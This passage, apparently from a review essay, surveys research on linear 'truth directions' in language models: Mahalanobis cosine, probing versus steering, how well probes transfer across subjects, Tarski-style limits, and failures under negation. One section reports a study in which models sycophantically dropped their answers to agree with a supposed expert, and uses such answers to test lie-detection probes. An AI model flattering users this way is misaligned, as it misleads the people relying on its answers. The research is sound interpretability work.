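Take weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But suppose the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, with no correlation between them. The Mahalanobis cosine is then

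$$\frac{1 - 9 \times 0.01}{1 + 9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.91}{1.09} \approx 0.83$$

The two probes give statements similar scores because the entry they weight differently barely varies. In the earlier example with correlated noise, by contrast, the Mahalanobis cosine between (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9), computed with the within-class covariance, is only 0.24, so those two probes score statements differently.

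This measure also copes with relabelling. When a relabelling turns $h$ into $Ah + c$ and $w$ into $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$ and the matrices cancel:

$$\big((A^{-1})^{\top}u\big)^{\top} A\Sigma A^{\top} \big((A^{-1})^{\top}v\big) = u^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is thus the same under either labelling, whereas their ordinary cosine can change a great deal.

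The covariance is computed from particular data, so how similar two probes appear depends on that data. If a new kind of text raised the variance of the second entry from 0.01 to 1, the correlation between the probes with weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3) would fall from 0.83 to −0.8, even though neither probe had changed. Two probes can therefore be interchangeable on simple facts about cities but give opposite readings on legal documents. The measure is useful for comparing probes over a stated range of conditions, and it also predicts how well a probe trained on one subject works on another.

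### Reading and steering favour different directions

Sadeghi and Becker studied a whole family of directions that runs from the Fisher discriminant to the class-mean difference:

$$w_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how much the direction accounts for the noise. At $\lambda = 0$ the direction is the Fisher discriminant, which accounts for the noise fully, and as $\lambda$ grows the direction approaches the class-mean difference. In the two-dimensional example with a correlation of 0.9, the weights are (1, −0.9) at $\lambda = 0$, (1, −0.45) at $\lambda = 1$ and nearly (1, 0) at $\lambda = 100$. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so $\Sigma_W$ had no inverse and they could not compute the Fisher discriminant. They therefore used only positive values of $\lambda$, measured in units of $\tau$, the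 average within-class variance per dimension.

They tested 14 of these directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with lists of true and false answers. For sentiment they used 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The steering score for truthfulness was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. Stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

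The probes worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the class-mean difference. Steering worked best at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the class-mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the model's preference only 21% to 64% as far as the class-mean difference did.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best steering directions were closer to the class-mean difference than the best probes were. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the class-mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. They counted a direction among the best if it was statistically indistinguishable from the top one, and in four of the 59 cases the best steering directions and the best probes overlapped.

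Simple geometry explains most of this result. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$, then most of a push along the best probes has no effect, because their cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is only 0.25 to 0.46. Pushes along these probes also disturb neutral text a little less, so they can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this does not make up for the loss. From the cosine and the allowed push size, Sadeghi and Becker predicted how the steering effect would vary along the family, and their predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 or more in all six combinations of model and property. They predicted the size of the effect less accurately. For truthfulness in LLaMA at $\lambda = \tau$, they predicted 38% of the class-mean difference's effect and measured 21%.

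For sentiment, the steering results depended on the texts used. In the main experiment, the best probes steered about as well as the class-mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better. But the probes used long extracts from the reviews, while steering started from the first 24 words and a stock phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the class-mean difference, and intermediate directions kept their advantage in only one model. The finding that reading and steering differ is therefore more reliable than any claim about which direction steers best.

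Steering tests are a poor way to check whether a probe is the right one, and a direction's performance as a probe is a poor guide to whether it will steer the model. In Gemma, the class-mean difference was nearly useless as a truthfulness probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but it still steered the model.

### Steering vectors are not unique either

A probe's weights are free to vary in directions where the training data do not. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe a similar freedom on the output side. For a small push $\alpha v$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output score is to each entry of the hidden state. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

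$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of them is "the" direction for truthfulness or politeness.

The argument holds only to the extent that such directions exist. $J$ also changes from one text to the next, so a push that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Two steering vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, which the proof does not establish.

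Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and had automatic classifiers rate the resulting texts. On average the ratings differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional cutoff for a negligible difference. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom has much effect on any given trait.

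A more interesting comparison used two vectors from different methods. One was the average difference in hidden states between prompts high and low in a trait, and the other was the direction in which those hidden states varied most. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the ratings never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were 123° apart and the ratings differed by 0.19. This may mean that very different vectors can have the same steering effect. But the ratings would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment, so the result is convincing only if each vector had a clear effect compared with no steering.

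Removing a direction raises a related problem. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a digit in a Sudoku grid clashed with another in its row. To find out whether the network used this information, they deleted the probe direction from the state:

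$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The network solved puzzles about as well as it did after they deleted a random direction. By contrast, setting one of the two internal states to zero at every step cut the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that accurate probes do not identify the directions the network depends on. This is fair, but the network may still use the information, because other directions can carry it too, as in *Refit the Probe*. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the best probe direction, (1, −0.9), leaves one dimension, which still separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.63. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the remaining ones can separate the statements nearly as well as the full set.

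### Readouts that need no learned axis

A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. A researcher keeps the hidden states, replaces the labels with ones unrelated to the property, and fits the same kind of probe again. The difference between the real score and the control score is the probe's selectivity. Azaria and Mitchell's test with shuffled labels was a simple version of this.

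Better controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, hidden states from some positions in the reasoning were more likely to lead to a correct answer than others, so a probe could have done well by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved only each position's success rate. In LLaMA, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls. Position alone accounts for only a small part of the probes' success.

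*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tests probes on untrained image models while keeping the original labels, whereas control tasks keep the network and change the labels. Even with random weights, a network computes many nonlinear functions of its input. If there are enough of them, some weighted sum will come close to almost any smooth function of the input, just as a sum of enough waves can trace almost any curve. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so in a wide enough network it can recover a property such as an object's position even though the network has learned nothing.

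To distinguish this case from one in which a property really organises the hidden states, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction backwards. A normal probe predicts the property from the hidden state. Reverse prediction uses a linear formula to predict the whole hidden state from the property, or from several properties $z$ at once, and asks how much of the variation it explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

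Here $\hat{h}(z)$ is the predicted hidden state and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. For a true/false label, the best prediction is the average hidden state of the relevant class. In the two-dimensional example with equal numbers of true and false statements, the label explains 0.25 of a total variance of 2.25, or 11%, even though the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95.

A single label can shift the hidden state only along one line, so it can explain at most the share of variance along the direction in which the state varies most. With $r$ independent properties, the maximum is the share along the $r$ perpendicular directions with the most variance. In the example, the maximum is 90%, and the label explains about an eighth of that.

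Kutluozen and colleagues first tried reverse prediction on small artificial networks whose inputs depended on two numbers. At a width of about 100, a probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from both an untrained network and a trained one, but reverse prediction showed a difference between them. At a width of 1,024, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network. They explained 78% in a network trained to report them, and 99% if the training also penalised large weights. The probes on both trained networks were perfect, so even among trained networks, a perfect probe did not show how much of the hidden state's variation the two numbers explained.

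They then applied it to DINOv3-B/16, a widely used vision model, using thousands of computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, against 33% for an untrained copy of the model. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the untrained copy's score to 66%. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's internal activity and 2% in the untrained copy's. In one of the two drawing styles, the variation explained was 35% of the ceiling for the trained model and 5% for the untrained copy.

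These results support only a limited version of the worry about random networks. At realistic sizes, training clearly made the positions easier to read, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned. But the positions were far from being the main axes of its activity. Larger versions of DINOv3 had more accurate probes but lower reverse scores, perhaps because a larger model represents more things besides position. The reverse test is also fallible. On two standard image benchmarks, trained models had better probes than untrained ones but lower reverse scores, because nearly all the variation in the untrained models lay along a few axes.

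These numbers can't be assumed to apply to truth probes, because all the tested models were vision models. There is also reason to expect language models to differ. An image contains the position of each object, but nothing in the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." shows that it is true. A random network contains no information about where Tokyo is, so however wide it is, it cannot sort unfamiliar statements by truth. Its activations could still reveal length, wording or the presence of "not", and a truth probe might rely on any of these that correlated with truth in its training data. Probing an untrained copy of the model would be a useful check for this.

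A direction with a low reverse score could still be a coordinate, because the score measures how prominent a property is, not whether its direction keeps its meaning. For example, height above sea level is a good coordinate, even though it accounts for very little of the variation in where people live compared with latitude and longitude.

### Is the class-mean difference more stable?

A defender of truth directions could still argue that the class-mean difference may be the real axis, and that the probe weights are just a way of reading it through the noise. The class-mean difference hardly varied between training samples in the chain-of-thought study, doesn't change when only the noise changes, and usually steers better than the weights.

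This is a good reason to compare class averages when checking whether the classes have moved. But the class-mean difference can be a bad readout. In Gemma, it had an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness, while the best direction of the family reached 0.97 on the same hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker found the same problem with sentiment and concluded that most of the length of Gemma's class-mean difference lay in directions that don't carry the property.

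A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the class-mean difference is (1, 2), and the entries are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 100. The class-mean difference gives more weight to the second entry, where the classes are further apart but the standard deviation is ten times as large, and its AUROC is 0.57. The Fisher weights, (1, 0.02), give the second entry almost no weight, and their AUROC is 0.76. Large noise also makes the class means harder to estimate from a small sample.

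Stability between samples of the same questions is also a much weaker property than persistence. It shows that repeating the experiment will give the same vector, but not that the vector will mean the same thing in a new context or after further training, or that the model uses it. The chain-of-thought study built a steering direction for each question from hidden states that had and had not led to the right answer. These directions raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%. Averaging them over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. The comparison favors the question-specific directions, because the hidden states used to build them may have contained the answer. But the result shows that averaging over many questions can lose whatever made the individual directions work.

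Others might look for a stable subspace, the space that several directions span, instead of a single direction. This fits with what Mueller and colleagues found, that a property is usually spread over many features. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. Most features responded to only one property, but steering a single feature often changed several other properties.

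A subspace can stay the same even when every direction within it rotates. In the example with correlated noise, (1, −0.9), (1, 0.9) and (1, 0) all lie in the same plane before and after the correlation reverses. This is trivial because the hidden state has only two entries, but it would be a substantial finding if ten dimensions out of 4,096 kept all the readable information about truth. Even then, scoring which of two statements the model treats as more likely to be true would require choosing weights within the subspace, and the best choice can rotate by 84° when only the noise changes.

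## Is there one truth direction for all subjects?

A probe trained on statements about cities would be more useful if it also worked on medicine or law, where labelled examples are harder to get. This requires the model to separate true from false along roughly the same direction in each subject. In one test, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Other researchers have found that probes fail as soon as the task changes.

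There are two competing hypotheses to explain these results. The orthogonality hypothesis is that each task has its own truth direction, roughly perpendicular to the others. The spectrum hypothesis is that the same hidden states contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all subjects to some that work in only one.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes transfer between seven question-answering datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The model answered each question, and a second language model judged whether the answer was correct. Probes were trained to predict this verdict from the first model's hidden state at the end of the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes usually did much worse on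 other datasets than on the one they were trained on, although they transferred fairly well among the general-knowledge datasets.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets, at above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, to show which of the hidden state's 3,584 entries each probe relies on. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the entries they relied on.

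More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. Azizian and colleagues then built the best weighted sum of six probes, one from each of the other datasets, using labels from the seventh to choose the weights. This also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh dataset, as did a larger classifier that routed each hidden state to some of 16 small networks. Only one method reliably kept false alarms on an unseen task below 30%, and it labelled only 24% of the correct answers as correct.

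The failures of transfer between subjects are convincing, but calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates the geometry. A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66°, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. The sparse probes are even weaker evidence of separate directions, because when several entries carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different entries to detect the same property.

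Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Correctness Is a Direction* and found smaller cosines. They gave five models questions with ready-made answers and averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, using about fifty questions per direction. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exams) and TruthfulQA. In three models, every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.16. Gemma-2-2B reached 0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA, and Qwen-2.5-7B reached 0.31 between ARC and MMLU.

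They also used the ARC direction to choose answers to other questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability.

| Questions | Direction from | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | ARC | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
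| HellaSwag (choosing a natural continuation) | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with separate directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions were nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy in biology by 20.4 points. The direction from MMLU's own biology questions gave no improvement, probably because Armstrong and colleagues had at most a few dozen examples to estimate it from. A badly estimated direction will look perpendicular to almost any other, which could explain the angle between the two.

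However, poor estimates are unlikely to explain every low cosine. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that class-mean differences between correct and hallucinated answers had cosines about seven times as large within a dataset as between datasets. In Mistral-7B, probes reached an average AUROC above 0.70 on a new dataset after adapting to only 500 labelled examples, so the activations still contained information that a frozen probe missed.

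### Directions shared by several kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) proposed the spectrum hypothesis in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

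They then tested the probes on two kinds of dishonesty. For sycophantic answers, they asked the model science questions with no further context, then asked again with a biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these answers, barely above chance.

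In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies here, because the user expected falsehoods. The ordinary probes again scored an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, because its training labels gave false statements the higher value. Reversing its scores so that true statements rank higher gives about 0.72, so the probe had partly learned ordinary truth.

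Finally, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each one. They concluded that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on single datasets miss it.

#### Predicting transfer from geometry

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where probes transferred almost perfectly, and explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine, which gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary, explained 98%.

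Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why. Let $s$ be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in the new subject, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For bell-curved scores, the earlier formula for AUROC becomes $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. If the classes are equally large, the Mahalanobis cosine depends on $s$ too:

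$$\cos_{\Sigma} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

The cosine here is between the old probe and the best probe for the new subject. The approximation holds when that best probe separates the classes very widely. For $s$ = 0, 1 and 2, the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, and the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, so the relationship between them is nearly linear over these values. Across 24 datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

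The close fit therefore follows mostly from how the two quantities are defined, and it does not explain why a model would treat sycophancy differently from geography. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled data from the new subject, and anyone with that data can measure the AUROC directly. But the result undermines arguments that use ordinary cosines to claim that different subjects have separate truth directions.

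#### Erasing directions step by step

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions in the same hidden states. They fitted a probe to all the datasets together, deleted its direction from every hidden state, and repeated this on what was left. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on each dataset, and the next four also did well on all of them. The researchers then deleted directions that only some of the datasets shared and fitted probes to each dataset separately. Most of these probes were accurate on their own dataset and near chance on the others.

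Ying and colleagues also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label, to erase information about truth for one kind of statement. New probes still worked perfectly on the other kinds, but each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. Neither a single shared direction nor a separate direction for each kind easily explains this. They also fitted a simple model in which any group of datasets may share some directions, and directions shared by three to six datasets received the most capacity. In this model, a shared direction can only improve transfer, so the model cannot describe an inversion.

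They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along these directions on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds of the correct answer by about 5% and 7%.

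The model may use the specific directions and not the general one, but the choice of test could explain the result equally well. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, which resemble the test questions, while the general direction also had to account for sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

### True statements and correct answers

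The two camps often label their data differently. Marks and Tegmark labelled their own statements as true or false, while Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's answers as correct or incorrect. The difference matters because a model usually gives the answer it treats as most likely to be true. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it treats this as a fact, a perfect belief probe would give the answer a high score, and the researcher would count that score as the probe's error.

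To predict such mistakes, a probe needs other clues, such as how hard the question is or how unfamiliar the topic is. Clues that help with arithmetic may be useless for biology, so directions for answer correctness could differ between tasks even if a single direction tracked belief in all of them. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) supports this account. It compared two kinds of probe for predicting whether a model would answer correctly, one using that model's hidden states and the other using a different model's. On complete test sets, the two did equally well on maths questions, and on factual questions the probes using a different model's states came close in two of three models. The different model has no access to what the first one believes, so much of the signal must be about the question.

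Probes trained on the truth of statements transfer better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU questions with a right or wrong answer filled in. These probes generally ranked the answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wording does not seem to explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and their negations. Their accuracy on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary was 0.50, while the original probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of Llama 2.

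Bao and colleagues also applied one of their probes to the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, about 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The model may treat many of its own mistakes as true, but a poor probe could give the same numbers.

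Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, and Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu took the hidden states from before this second question and kept only confident judgements. This gives four average hidden states: $\mu_A$ for correct answers that the model endorsed, $\mu_B$ for correct ones it rejected, $\mu_C$ for wrong ones it endorsed and $\mu_D$ for wrong ones it rejected. From these come a direction for self-judgement and one for correctness:

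$$w_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big]$$

$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big]$$

The self-judgement and correctness directions add up to $\mu_A - \mu_D$, so comparing endorsed correct answers with rejected wrong ones mixes the two. On answers where the model misjudged itself, the self-judgement direction transferred between maths and films in every model. The correctness direction was below chance in every case, so it ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones more often than not. Even a plain class-mean difference between correct and wrong answers followed the model's judgement in all eight transfers.

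Lu takes this as a warning that transfer does not show that a probe detects correctness. The result is more encouraging for reading beliefs, because the part that carried over between subjects matched the model's own view. However, Lu deliberately selected these conflicts, and a model's "Yes" to a question about its own answer is only one sign of belief.

The choice of labels does not explain the whole dispute. Armstrong and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, as Bao and colleagues did with MMLU, but the direction they found on ARC still helped much less on TruthfulQA than the direction they found on TruthfulQA itself.

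### One shared axis or a sum of separate ones

Two subjects may share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other, because the probe will also use clues that exist only in the subject it was trained on. A probe trained on both subjects can also succeed when they share no direction.

In this example, each hidden state has four entries. The first averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every subject. The other three correspond to subjects A, B and C, in that order. Each averages 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in its own subject, and 0 in the others. All entries have independent noise with a variance of 1. The best weights for subject A are (1, 3, 0, 0), and the best weights for A and B together are (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0). For comparison, the table includes a version in which the first entry contains no information.

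| Probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared entry, trained on A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shared entry, trained on A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Shared entry used alone | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No shared entry, trained on A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No shared entry, trained on A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When there is a shared entry, the probe trained on A scores only 0.67 on B, even though another direction would score 0.92 on every subject. The probe trained on both A and B is almost perfect on both whether or not they share an entry, because it can add their separate directions together. The two cases can only be told apart by testing the probe on subject C, which was not used in training.

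This is a problem for the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets, because they tested it on new examples from the same datasets. Finding five general directions in a row doesn't rule out dataset-specific directions, because if each dataset has five of its own, adding them up in five different ways can give five perpendicular directions that all work on every dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, which could explain why it steers badly.

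Azizian and colleagues have more direct evidence of such sums. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding together the weights of seven separate probes, and both fell slightly short of the specialised probes. Adding perpendicular directions has this effect, because each new one brings in noise. If $k$ subjects have perpendicular directions of equal strength, with class averages at 1 and −1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the summed probe has

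$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

in each subject. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this falls from almost exactly 1 for a single subject to 0.98 for seven.

Such a sum would still consist of directions that the model had learned. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, their probes for statements about animals had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The researcher would only choose which directions to add. The resulting axis would be a convenient readout for the subjects included in the sum, but there would be no reason to expect it to work on other subjects.

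To do well on every dataset as labelled, the combined probe also has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary conversation and below them when the user has asked for dishonesty. It therefore tracks something like honesty towards the user. That may be what a lie detector needs, but the probe's direction cannot be a coordinate for belief, because a model can pretend that Berlin is in France without treating this as true.

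The case for a shared coordinate is much stronger for plain factual statements, where probes have repeatedly worked on subjects missing from their training data. Nobody has yet shown the same for sycophancy or pretence.

### Sentences about the probe

No probe can be right about every sentence, however well it transfers. The complex-systems researcher Abel Jansma argues this in *Truth is not a direction* (2026), using a method that the logician Alfred Tarski applied to mathematics. Suppose a probe labels every English sentence TRUE or FALSE and is always right. Now consider the sentence L: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

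L is the sentence "The probe labels this sentence FALSE." If the probe labels L as TRUE, then L is false. If the probe labels L as FALSE, then L is true. The label is wrong in both cases, so no probe can always be right.

A real probe always gives some score, so running it on L produces a mistake rather than a paradox. This also answers the objection that L is meaningless, because whether a particular probe scored L FALSE is an ordinary fact about what a computer did.

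The phrase "this sentence" may still seem like a trick, but mathematics can do without it. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) gives the formal version. Assign a code number $\ulcorner\theta\urcorner$ to every sentence $\theta$ of arithmetic, and suppose that some formula $\Gamma$ picks out the codes of exactly the true sentences. The diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence $\lambda$ for which

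$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\Gamma(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$$

But if $\Gamma$ picks out the true sentences, then $\lambda \leftrightarrow \Gamma(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$ as well, which is a contradiction. A probe with a fixed cut-off is a computation, so arithmetic can express it, and the probe must misclassify some arithmetical sentence. For a large language model, that sentence would probably have to spell out billions of weights, making it far too long for the model to process. The English version avoids this by referring to the probe by name.

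Jansma also tested the argument on a real probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained on 120 sentences correctly classified about 94% of 36 others, but its scores for sentences like L varied widely. This adds little to the proof, since a probe trained on so few simple sentences might give erratic scores for any unusual one.

Allowing degrees of truth helps only partly. If truth runs from 0 to 1 and "not" turns $x$ into $1-x$, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value $x = 1 - x = 0.5$. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is completely true, so its score should be 1. Otherwise it is completely false, so its score should be 0. One could forbid sentences that compare a score with an exact cutoff, but the language could then express less.

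The argument applies equally to a nonlinear classifier or an encyclopaedia, so it is no reason to think that truth is less linear than any other property. It also requires sentences that can refer to the probe, so it doesn't apply to the claim that a direction is a coordinate for statements about cities, chemistry and history, none of which mention the probe's score. Tarski's theorem likewise allows a richer language to define truth for a more limited one.

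For belief, the contradiction disappears even without such a restriction, because a belief probe only has to match what the model treats as true. If the model treats L as true and the probe matches this, L is false. If the model treats L as false and the probe matches that, L is true. In both cases, the probe is right about the model's belief and the model is wrong about L. A contradiction would return only if the model were always right about the probe's scores.

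## Layers, negation and instructions

A truth direction can fail even when the topic stays the same. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" draw on the same knowledge, but a probe trained on sentences like the first can label true sentences like the second false, and false ones true, in nearly all cases. Probes can also fail when researchers read a different layer, add a question to the prompt or put typos in the statement.

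### Sentences containing "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers using three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Classifiers trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

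Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative scientific facts to the training data. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some property that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. The second test is weaker evidence against probes than it looks, because only about 3% of the training sentences were negated, so a classifier could misclassify most of them and still fit the data well. These classifiers, like the originals, were nonlinear.

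Probes work on negated statements when they are refitted. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new probes on negated versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, both linear and nonlinear probes did as well as on the originals. The hidden states therefore still contain the information about truth, and the failure comes from using a frozen probe.

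Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a probe may detect "close association". Beijing and China are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", but a matching pair makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. The log-probability a model assigns to a statement shows the same reversal. In LLaMA-2-70B, it correlated with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France the highest probability of any country. In Jayabahu's game, too, two properties always agree in the training data and always disagree in the test.

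Some of the errors may come from the model itself. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A probe that ignores "not" might then be right about what the model treats as true. But model errors can't explain a probe's failures on statements where a refitted probe succeeds.

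### A truth direction and an association direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are at work. They approximated the hidden state of a statement as

$$\hat{h} = \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

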